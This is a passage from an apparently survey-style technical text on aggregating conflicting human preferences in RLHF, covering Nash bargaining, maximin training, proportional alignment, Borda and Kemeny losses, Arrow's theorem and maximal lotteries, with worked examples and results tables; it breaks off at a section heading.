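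Companies or states may have a natural disagreement point, such as the systems they would build alone. Annotators have none, so the developer has to supply one. The reference policy is an obvious candidate, but it can block any change. If the reference policy always wrote a, no other policy would give source 1 as much, and bargaining would leave the policy unchanged. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) first finds a competitive equilibrium between the objectives, then uses the losses there as the disagreement point. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies bargaining to every update of a language model with a method called Nash-MTL, whose disagreement point is leaving the model as it is. The method takes a weighted sum of the rewards' gradients, where each weight is one divided by the dot product of that reward's gradient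 and the combined update. Doubling one gradient halves its weight, so no reward can dominate through its scale alone.

With three or more sources, the Nash product also leaves out deals among only some of them. It assumes that if the sources don't all agree, there is no agreement. In the running example, sources 1 and 2 would both do better with b than with d, sources 2 and 3 with c, and sources 3 and 1 with a. If any two sources could decide without the third, d would not be chosen.

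### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought maximin to language models. They begin with an argument against using one reward model for a divided population. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. Let η be group u's share, and let D bound the size of the features that the reward model uses. The distance between the pooled reward parameters and the group's own is then at least

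ε(1 − η) / (4D),

where ε measures how much further group u's preferences lie from some group j than any other group's do. A small group with unusual preferences therefore suffers most. A second bound carries this mismatch over to the trained policy, comparing the group's value under that policy with its value under a policy trained for the group alone.

The theorem is less informative for three groups than for two. With two groups, ε is the distance between them. In the running example, any two of the three sources disagree on four of the six pairs of responses, so all three are equally far apart, ε is zero and the bound disappears. The theorem also compares a shared policy with one tailored to each group, a standard that no shared policy can meet when groups want different things. Even d gives each source 0.55, while its own favourite would give it 1. Separate rewards let the developer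 see the conflict and choose a compromise, but they do not remove this gap.

In the first stage, the developer chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every annotator to the model that best predicts that annotator's comparisons, retrains each model on its members' data, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In the second stage, each training step finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to increase that group's reward. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no fixed zero, so adding a constant to one group's scores doesn't affect the model's predictions but can change which group has the lowest expected reward.

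Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the idea on film reviews with GPT-2, a small language model. A simulated majority of 80 per cent preferred positive reviews, and the rest preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were positive and short. They then used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups, A and B. The table shows results for one of their three datasets. Accuracy is the share of a group's comparisons that the single reward model predicted correctly, and the win rate is measured against the model before training.

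| Training data, A to B | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Win rate for A | Win rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maximin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Once group A had twice as many annotators as group B, the pooled reward model predicted group B's choices no better than chance. The case for maximin training is weaker than the last row suggests. The learned mixture came from 60 simulated annotators split evenly between the groups, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. Over that row, group B gained 8 points and group A gained 1.5. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points. The other two datasets also showed gains over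 the 1:1 model, of between 0.8 and 2.9 points for each group.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) finds that maximin training does much worse when some groups supply far fewer comparisons than others. If the worst-off group is also the one whose reward model had the least data, the whole policy depends on the poorest estimate. The paper's remedy is to learn features that the groups share, so that comparisons from one group improve the reward estimates for the rest.

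*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) drops the reward models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons directly, and minimises

(1 − χ) · (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ · (largest group loss).

Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary training on the average, and setting it to 1 gives training for the worst group only. A group's loss measures how badly the policy predicts its comparisons. Using this loss avoids comparing rewards, but it can bias training toward a group that answers almost at random. That group's loss stays high whatever the policy does, so training can concentrate on the group without benefiting it.

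The lowest of several rewards equals their lowest weighted sum over all possible weights, and *MPO* (2025) uses this to connect maximin training with weighted-sum training. A maximin policy maximises a weighted sum whose weights fall on the sources with the lowest rewards. In the running example with an even reference policy, symmetry makes those weights equal. Maximin with a KL penalty of τ = 0.05 therefore gives the same policy as equal weights did, and writes d only 32 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.005, it writes d 90 per cent of the time.

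### One guarantee for several welfare functions

In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) separate the statistical problem of learning each party's preferences from the choice of a rule for combining them. In their opening example, half of a population scores options A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half at 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons tie on every pair, so a single reward model scores all three equally. With a separate reward function for each half, both maximin and the Nash product pick B. B gives each half 0.5 with certainty, whereas a coin toss between A and C would give each half 0.5 only on average.

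Labels that link comparisons to parties are essential here. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that, with only one comparison from each unlabelled annotator, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences.

Zhong and colleagues assume M parties, each supplying n comparisons. Party m's reward is linear in d known features of a response, and the parties' rewards differ along only r directions, with r much smaller than d. The algorithm estimates all the rewards jointly and draws a confidence region around each. It then scores every candidate policy by the welfare it would produce under the least favourable rewards in those regions, and selects the policy with the best such score. This caution stops the policy from exploiting a reward estimate that rests on little data. With probability at least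 1 − p, the welfare of the chosen policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

C\* · √[(r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/p)) / n].

C\* is large when the comparisons provide little information about responses that the optimal policy would write. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the error, and extra parties divide the work of learning the shared directions. The same bound holds for the average, the Nash product and the minimum, so switching between them does not change the rate of learning, but it can change C\* because each welfare function has its own optimal policy. No algorithm can achieve a worst-case error below a constant times C\*·√(r/n), which leaves a gap of about √r between the upper and lower bounds even when there are many parties.

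In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the method came closer to the best Nash product than either separate estimation for each party or a pooled reward model. More data helped separate estimation catch up, but the pooled model still fell well short. The guarantees cover only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt, so they don't apply to compromises such as the equal lottery over a, b and c.

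The Nash version also depends on a constant, C₀, that the developer adds to every reward to keep it positive. Comparisons provide no information about C₀, and Zhong and colleagues note that changing it can change which policy scores highest. Suppose one option gives two parties 0.5 each and another gives them 1 and 0.2. The products are 0.25 and 0.2, so the even option wins. If we add 1 to every reward, the products become 2.25 and 2.4, and the uneven option wins. Adding a constant has the same effect as lowering the disagreement point, and with a very large constant the Nash product ranks options almost exactly as a plain sum does.

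### Shares in proportion to size

If 51 per cent of annotators prefer one of two responses, both a policy trained on pooled rewards and one trained by Nash learning will always produce that response, unless a KL penalty prevents this. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose that it should appear about 51 per cent of the time. They group evaluators by first choice, with wₖ as the share of the population that ranks response k first. A rule satisfies their axiom of population-proportional alignment at level α if π(k), the probability of response k, is at least α·wₖ for every k. At α = 1 each group gets at least its full share, and at α = 0.5 each gets at least half its share. Their second axiom limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting. They also require Pareto efficiency and monotonicity, which means that a response never loses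 probability when someone ranks it higher.

Random dictatorship satisfies all four axioms, but it requires knowing everyone's first choice. Pairwise proportions determine first choices when there are only two responses, but not always when there are more. In the running example, suppose one third of the population ranks the responses d, a, b, c, another third b, c, a, d, and the last third c, a, b, d. Every majority is the same as in the original table, at two to one, but now a third of the population ranks d first and nobody ranks a first.

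Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits. Everyone who ranks response k first prefers it to every other response, so wₖ cannot exceed

uₖ = the smallest value of P(k ≻ y) over all other responses y.

Their algorithm chooses response k with probability uₖ/Σuⱼ. Every group gets at least 1/Σuⱼ of its proportional share, and the developer can compute this figure from the comparisons. In the running example all four limits uₖ are 1/3, so the policy chooses each response a quarter of the time. All three groups get 75 per cent of their share, whichever of the two populations produced the data. No method that uses only pairwise proportions can guarantee a level above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses. This bound is 1 for two responses and 0.1 for twenty.

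Proportional alignment also conflicts with the principle that a Condorcet winner should always win, since that principle would give all the probability to a response backed by 51 per cent. The developer can move between proportionality and this principle by multiplying each uₖ by exp(β·uₖ), where β is an adjustable parameter. At β = 0 the policy is proportional, and as β grows it concentrates on the response with the highest uₖ, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists.

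In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, raising β increased the win rate against a randomly chosen film from 60 to 78 per cent but reduced α from 0.49 to zero. Standard RLHF and Nash learning had win rates of 78 and 77 per cent, both with an α of zero. Results with the language model Qwen2.5-3B were less clear. On made-up questions about favourite colours, the proportional policy had an α of only 0.09 and a win rate of 62 per cent, compared with zero and 86 per cent for DPO. On realistic prompts where groups preferred different styles, α was 0.50 for the proportional policy and 0.38 for DPO, with almost equal win rates. Where groups preferred different levels of expertise, α was 0.14 and 0.13. Kim and colleagues blame noise from GPT-4.1, which judged which group each response suited.

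Groups can also take turns getting the response they prefer. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) treats each prompt in a series as an election with one winning response. A group's entitlement grows with its size and with the number of prompts on which its members agree. The weakest standard guarantees that a large enough group gets a response it supports on one prompt. A stronger standard requires that at least one member receive the group's whole entitlement. No single response has to be a compromise, but a group that cares about only one prompt may lose that one and win others instead.

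### Comparing policies by rank

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, keep the fairness of maximin without relying on the scale of each source's rewards. For each source, they measure the fraction of all possible policies that the source considers worse than the chosen one. Doubling a source's rewards or adding a constant leaves this fraction unchanged. To make the fraction well defined for tasks with many steps, they describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the fraction of policies is measured as a share of its volume.

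A policy is q-quantile fair if every source ranks it above at least a fraction q of the polytope. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy reaches q = 1/e, or about 37 per cent, for any number of sources. The policy at the polytope's centre of gravity achieves this whatever the sources' rewards, because any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. Their algorithm looks for the highest q possible for the given sources. For one prompt with four responses, the polytope is the set of all lotteries over the responses, and the guarantee is 42 per cent. In the running example the best policy is again d, which every source ranks above 50 per cent of lotteries, compared with 46 per cent for the equal lottery over a, b and c.

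They also adapt the proportional veto core, which lets a coalition with a share s of the sources veto a share s of the policies. Two of the three sources can therefore block a policy if more than a third of all lotteries are better for both of them. Only 16 per cent of lotteries are better than d for both source 1 and source 2, and the same holds for the other pairs. So d is in the core, although for each pair of sources there is a response that both prefer to it. Some other rules are much harder to compute. Finding the policy that is optimal for the largest number of sources is NP-hard, and so is finding one that comes close to that number.

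Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. The agents cared about different warehouses and stated their losses on randomly chosen scales. The table reports the Gini index (lower is more equal) and the geometric mean (higher is better) of the agents' rewards, with each agent's rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Gini, 5 agents | Mean, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Mean, 10 agents |
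|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Highest sum of quantiles | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest minimum quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum and leximin used the raw scales, so the experiment mostly shows the harm that arbitrary scales do. Leximin on rescaled rewards would have been a stronger baseline. Quantiles, like rescaled rewards, depend on which options are on the list. If we add the terrible response e again, source 1 ranks d above 89 per cent of lotteries and the other two rank it above 77 per cent. The rule then shifts towards c, which benefits sources 2 and 3. For a language model, almost every possible string is gibberish, so measuring volume over all policies would do little to help choose between sensible answers.

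### Keeping several reward models

A developer can also keep the rewards separate. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small, weighted ensemble of reward models to represent the population. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Only the order of each model's scores matters, so the models don't need a common scale. The method doesn't require labels linking comparisons to annotators, but several annotators must judge each pair.

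A modest number of models is enough for approximate calibration. If we could draw k annotators at random and copy their preferences, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k), however large the population. With 25 models, that is at most 0.01. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known proportions, so Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. They also prove that a developer can remove the models whose preferences differ most from the population's while making calibration worse by only a limited amount. This matters if an extreme model would give high ratings to responses that nearly everyone rejects.

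On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models built on Llama-3-8B had lower error than any single reward model that picks a winner for each pair, and improvement slowed at around six models. This benchmark is lenient because it excludes predictions such as a 60–40 split, which a single Bradley–Terry model can also make. A single model cannot, however, supply several policies that pursue different ends. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a system could show these policies' answers side by side or merge them into one, pick the policy that suits a particular user, or draw a policy at random according to the weights.

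Random drawing again gives proportional shares, and it has the same problem with first choices. The three original sources in the running example form a perfectly calibrated ensemble, and sampling from it produces a, b and c. The three alternative rankings, which put d first for a third of the population, are also perfectly calibrated, but sampling from them produces b, c and d. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot determine which response most people would choose from a longer list. To find that out, annotators would have to rank several responses or pick the best of them.

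## The voting rule inside a pooled reward model

Many developers pool the comparisons from all their annotators and fit one Bradley–Terry reward model, rather than using any of the rules described so far. Pooling also settles conflicts between sources by a fixed rule, which closely matches one that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the 18th century.

### Why the fit is a Borda count

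The Borda score B(y) of a response y is its average win rate against the other responses, that is, the average of P(y ≻ z) over all z ≠ y. If a developer knows all the population preferences exactly, weights every pair of responses equally, and can give each response any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation in the proof to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

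The developer minimises

L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

summing over all ordered pairs of different responses. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z), summing over every z other than y.

The left side is the expected number of contests y wins under the model. The right side is the number y wins on average, which is (m − 1)·B(y) if there are m responses. Adding ½ to both sides, as if y also tied with itself, turns the left side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all m responses. This function is the same for every y and increases with t, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

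The proof assumes that the best scores are finite, but they are not if everyone prefers one response to all the others, because raising that response's score always improves the fit. A small penalty on large rewards solves this. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that with this penalty, each response's actual win rate equals its predicted win rate plus a fixed multiple of its reward, so the order stays the same.

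With only two responses, the fitted reward model always scores the majority's choice higher. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) notes that the best gap between the two scores is log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of people who prefer the first response, and this is positive whenever P is above one half. With a third response, the majority's choice can lose. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Over all pairs and people, red has 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model scores red highest. Red has the most wins because everyone prefers it to green, but most people put blue first, so blue would beat either of the other colours in a direct vote.

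This result does not depend on a cycle, since scores of 3, 2 and 1 for blue, red and green would agree with every majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes preferences like these, which some reward function can represent but the Bradley–Terry model cannot, from preferences that no reward function can represent.

Many developers replace the proportions with majority labels before training. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer blue to red, the developers record the pair as a win for blue. Every P is then 1 or 0, and B(y) becomes the share of contests that y wins. Ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule. Blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so blue now has the highest reward. Developers who discard the proportions as noise therefore change the voting rule, which can change which response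 wins.

In the running example, a, b and c each have a Borda score of 5/9 against the other three responses, and d has 1/3, so d ranks last despite having the highest total reward. If we set d's fitted reward to 0, the others each get log 2, or about 0.69. These rewards reproduce every comparison with d exactly, but they predict an even split in each comparison among a, b and c, where the majorities form a cycle. With τ = 0.05 and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy produces each of a, b and c about a million times as often as d. Majority labels would also rank d last, because it loses all three of its contests.

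Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, but Borda measures acceptability by rank, so it does not reflect how close d comes in value to each source's second choice.

No way of fitting the same data can reliably recover the total reward. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, any method can misjudge the average reward by an arbitrarily large amount, and this holds with just two responses and two sources who answer with Bradley–Terry noise. Suppose 70 per cent of the pooled answers favour y. Each source may score y about 0.85 higher than the alternative, or one may score it 9.2 higher while the other scores it 0.4 lower. The average lead is 0.85 in the first case and 4.4 in the second. Nash learning faces the same ambiguity, although it can lose less total reward than Borda in the worst case.

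### Copies of a response count as extra opponents

A response's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose we add an exact duplicate of b to the running example and count the contest between the two copies as a tie. The Borda scores become 7/12 for a, 13/24 for each copy of b, 1/2 for c and 1/3 for d. The three-way tie between a, b and c breaks in favour of a because a now beats b twice, while c loses to b twice.

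The sources' preferences have not changed, and the duplicate adds no new option. Yet if the reference policy produces a and b equally often, the policy trained at τ = 0.05 now produces a about 16 times as often as b. Anyone who chooses which responses to compare can therefore favour a response by adding copies of another that it beats.

Developers can merge exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder to handle. A language model's answers to a prompt tend to repeat a few ideas in different words. Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy barely changes the existing rewards and the copy gets nearly the same reward as the original, a test the standard fit fails.

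Their alternative gives each response a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible responses for which y is the nearest candidate. The loss becomes

−Σ w(y)·w(z)·P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y)·r(y)²,

where λ sets the penalty on large rewards. Suppose a, b, c and d each start with a weight of 1/4. An exact duplicate of b takes half of b's weight, so the two copies together count as one opponent, and a, b and c tie again. Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on language-model answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard reward model much more than the weighted one.

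The guarantee requires win rates to change smoothly across the space of responses, and it depends on how the developer measures distance. If two medical answers differ only in recommending 5 or 50 milligrams of a drug, a measure based on wording could treat them as near-copies, although one dose may be dangerous. If a measure places paraphrases far apart, they would still count as separate opponents. The boundaries of the space also matter, because a response on the edge of a large empty region gets a large weight.

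### Unanimous preferences that a reward model reverses

If every response has its own free score, the fit satisfies unanimity. When everyone prefers y to z, y does at least as well as z against every other response and beats z directly, so y has the higher Borda score. But a practical reward model must also score responses outside its training data. In a simple version, a frozen language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Training adjusts only the weights.

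*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and other standard convex losses, and it holds even if every source supplies a complete ranking and every pair has the same number of comparisons.

For example, suppose four responses p, q, s and s′ have two features, length and accuracy, both measured relative to s. Sources 1 and 2 give accuracy four times the weight of length, while source 3 rewards only short answers. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry fit to the three sources' complete rankings.

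| | Length | Accuracy | Sources 1 and 2 | Source 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.87 |
| q | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.53 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s′ | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Response s′ is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than s, so all three sources prefer it. But the fitted weights, about 0.34 for length and 0.19 for accuracy, rank s′ below s. Length gets a substantial positive weight because two of the three sources prefer p to q, which differ only in length. Ranking s′ above s would require an accuracy weight more than twice as large as the length weight, which would worsen the predictions for the other pairs.

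*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares the mechanism to a limited budget. When sources disagree about a pair of responses, a large reward gap in either direction conflicts with some of their answers, so these comparisons keep the model's weights small. Common comparisons, and those between responses with very different features, have the most influence on how the fit distributes this limited weight. A unanimous preference between two similar responses has very little influence.

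The published construction of Ge and colleagues uses three responses and a slightly shifted copy of each. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out an incorrect weight vector in the proof, but the error is easy to fix and the theorem stands. Like the example, the construction relies on nearly identical responses, so it shows that reversals are possible but not that they do much harm. In the example, if the reference policy wrote s and s′ equally often, a policy trained at τ = 0.05 would write s only about 5 per cent more often than s′.

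More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and, if the parameters are suitably bounded, to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Three sources and two features are enough, but more flexible models need more responses. For a polynomial of degree k, the construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. They conjecture that the result also holds for transformers of a fixed size.

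They also propose treating written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the sources. A few principles will agree on a pair of responses more often than a large group of people will, so violations of unanimity matter more. For example, a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could still get the higher reward.

Better data can restore unanimity for linear rewards. Each comparison corresponds to the difference between two lists of features, which has a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, even between responses outside the training data. The proof requires at least two sources with different preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy do not determine how many comparisons would be enough. Developers can equalise the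 lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly is much harder when there are hundreds of features. Even with ideal data, the fitted reward can contradict a majority ranking that a linear reward could represent.

Ge and colleagues change the voting rule instead. Majority labels alone do not solve the problem, because they do not distinguish a 51 per cent preference from a unanimous one. If the features make it impossible to satisfy every majority, a linear rule that uses only these labels may reverse a unanimous preference. Their rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the responses that some set of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The method assumes that such weights exist, and the number of linear programs it solves can grow with the square of the number of responses.

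Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by adding a separate adjustment to each response's linear reward. Their method enforces unanimous preferences and the majority preferences that remain after enough are removed to break any cycles. It keeps both the adjustments and the errors of the linear part small. Only the linear part, which may still make mistakes, can score new responses. The test used 500 questions, each with four AI-written statements ranked by five people. A linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2 per cent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of the other majority preferences, while the new method reversed 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. Both models were fitted to these same comparisons, so the results do not show how well either handles new statements.

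Adding features cannot remove a majority cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's avoidable prediction error into error from features that fail to distinguish responses and error from comparisons that no set of scores can reproduce. When two-thirds majorities form a cycle over three responses, features that distinguish all three remove the first error but not the second.

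In tests on preferences for jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring layer, extra features could not raise the lowest possible error, because the layer could ignore them. Disagreement alone therefore cannot explain why a model with more features did worse.

### Losses for other voting rules

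Changing the training loss can change the voting rule. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. An, Nakshbandi and Du approximate it with the loss

σ(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))/T),

where y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and T is a temperature. The loss is close to 0 when the model ranks the pair as the annotator did by a clear margin, and close to 1 when it clearly ranks them the other way. As T approaches zero, the average loss becomes the share of comparisons that the model gets wrong. They prove that the resulting ranking is the best by the Kemeny standard among those the model can represent.

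The next table compares the first-placed responses under the three rules.

| | Colours | Running example | Running example with two copies of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Red | a, b and c tie | a |
| Copeland | Blue | a, b and c tie | a |
| Kemeny | Blue | a, b and c tie | a |

All three rules put d last and are sensitive to the duplicate. Changing the loss can protect a majority favourite such as blue, but it cannot recover the strength of the sources' preferences.

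An and colleagues also propose a loss for the Copeland rule. If Δ is the reward gap in favour of the annotator's choice, the loss is −S(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ², where S rises from near −1 to near 1 and flattens at both ends. They prove that the gap that minimises the loss for any single pair favours the majority's choice, but this is also true of the Bradley–Terry loss. This result does not imply that the loss produces a Copeland ranking when one set of scores has to fit many pairs.

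As S approaches a sharp step and the penalty λ approaches zero, the loss becomes a count of wrongly ranked comparisons, so minimizing it approximates Kemeny's rule. A large penalty keeps all the gaps small, and S is almost a straight line in that range, so the ranking is again Borda's. Fitting an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to majority labels is a more direct way to obtain Copeland's ranking.

The experiments used simulated preferences over five, seven or nine responses, each with its own free score. The Kemeny loss produced rankings closer to the Kemeny optimum than the Bradley–Terry loss did. The Copeland loss usually found the Copeland winner when majorities were clear, but was less reliable near ties. These tests do not show whether the losses work for a language model. Finding an exact Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, and the smooth Kemeny loss is almost flat where the model is confidently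 wrong, so training may fail to correct the worst mistakes. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn more generally that a property encouraged only through a loss can fail unnoticed.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, in its standard form, concerns a finite number of sources, at least two, and at least three responses. Each source ranks all the responses, possibly with ties. A rule must turn every possible combination of these rankings into a collective ranking that is also complete and transitive. No rule can do this and meet all three of the following conditions:

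1. Unanimity: if every source strictly prefers y to z, the collective ranking puts y above z.
2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of y and z depends only on how each source ranks those two responses.
3. No dictator: no source exists whose strict preferences always determine the collective ranking.

Dong and colleagues cite Arrow when they explain that no single reward can consistently represent comparisons that form a cycle. The existence of cycles is enough to show this. Arrow's theorem also covers every other way of producing a collective ranking. It doesn't rule out aligning a system with many people, because a developer can give up one of its conditions or assumptions.

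A pooled reward model with a free score for each response does not satisfy independence. Suppose the three people who put blue first swap red and green, so that they rank the colours blue, green, red. Blue then has 6 wins, green 5 and red 4. Blue overtakes red although nobody has changed their ranking of those two colours. In practice, the reward gap between two answers can depend on which other answers the developer collected.

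Developers can also use the sources' numerical rewards, not only their rankings. Adding up the rewards satisfies all three conditions if independence means that the comparison of two responses depends only on the rewards of those two responses. In the running example, this rule chooses d. It requires a common unit of reward, which comparisons do not provide. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the theorem still applies to numerical scores if we can rescale each source's scores separately. Rescaling every source's rewards to run from 0 to 1 creates a common unit but violates independence again, which is why adding the terrible response e changed the winner from d to c.

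A developer can also give up the full ranking, since a policy only has to answer the prompt. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) notes that some standards for single-winner elections, such as choosing whatever a majority ranks first, have no clear equivalent for a reward model. The developer can apply those standards to the policy instead.

However, relaxing transitivity slightly doesn't help much. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if only strict collective preferences have to be transitive, the other conditions still imply that some group of sources decides whenever its members agree, and that each member has a veto. If that group includes everyone, the rule ranks one response above another only when all the sources agree. In the running example they don't all agree on any pair, so all four responses tie. The developer still needs a way to choose one response, and doing so leaves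 the problem of sources that misreport their preferences.

The theorem also assumes that the rule handles every combination of rankings. Suppose instead that responses differ only in length, and that each source has an ideal length and prefers the closer of any two responses that are both shorter or both longer than it. Majorities then cannot form a cycle. But responses usually differ in several ways, and this restriction would exclude disagreements like the one between a, b and c.

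Finally, a policy can randomise. Ordinary RLHF policies already do, but randomising alone does not avoid the theorem. Dividing each response's probability by its probability under the reference policy gives ratios that rank the responses in the same order as their rewards, and that order is still a collective ranking. To avoid the theorem, the developer has to choose the probabilities by a different rule.

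Random dictatorship, which follows a randomly drawn source, never chooses a response that every source considers worse than another. Between any two responses, the chance of choosing one depends only on how many sources prefer it, and no single source always decides. However, the outcome depends on chance, and every source may do worse on average than it would under a compromise such as d, as in the running example.

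## Majority cycles, maximal lotteries and Nash learning between two policies

Pairwise comparisons don't always reveal the sources' first choices, so a developer who has only comparisons may be unable to run a random dictatorship. Like a random dictatorship, a maximal lottery gives each response a probability without ranking the responses, but a developer can compute it from the population preference P alone. Nash learning trains a language model towards such a lottery by having two policies compete to write the response that a randomly chosen source prefers.

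### Condorcet winners and maximal lotteries

A Condorcet winner is a response w with P(w ≻ y) > 1/2 for every other response y. There is at most one, since two would have to beat each other, and there may be none if majority preferences form a cycle.

To cover both cases, let M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y) be the majority margin of y over y′. A lottery p over the responses is maximal if

Σ p(y) · q(y′) · M(y, y′) ≥ 0 for every lottery q,

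summing over all pairs y and y′. In other words, if we draw one response from p and another from q, a random source is at least as likely to prefer the one from p.

A maximal lottery always exists. By the minimax theorem, some lottery p wins at least half the time against every lottery q, as in the game between two policies under one shared preference. The expected margin is twice the win rate minus one, so p's expected margin is never negative.

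If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery assigns it probability 1, even if the other responses form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves the converse for populations without ties, that a maximal lottery assigns probability 1 to a response only if that response is a Condorcet winner. With no Condorcet winner, every maximal lottery in such a population mixes at least three responses, all from the Smith set. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it.

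The same paper argues that mixing should be the normal case. If three annotators rank n responses at random, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n, and with many annotators it falls almost as fast as 1/n. The result still holds if some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences stay within fixed limits. But real answers to a prompt differ in quality in ways most people recognise, and random rankings leave this out.

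### From elections to language models

Germain Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed their theory in 1984. Halpern and colleagues note that other researchers later rediscovered the idea under different names. One rediscovery came from work on dueling bandits, a learning problem in which a system repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. Earlier methods typically looked for a Condorcet winner. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues instead looked for what they called a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that beats or ties every other policy. One of their algorithms runs two independent copies of the same learner against each other, as the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes.

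Munos and colleagues brought this approach to language models as Nash learning from human feedback. They train a preference model to estimate P(y ≻ y′), the probability that response y is preferred to response y′, and then look for a policy that no other policy beats. For a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no KL penalty, that policy is a maximal lottery.

P already merges all the sources, so the two policies in this game do not represent two sides of a disagreement. The game has two players however many sources there are. Populations with the same pairwise proportions also have the same maximal lottery, even if a third of the sources rank d first, as in the alternative version of the running example.

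### The running example

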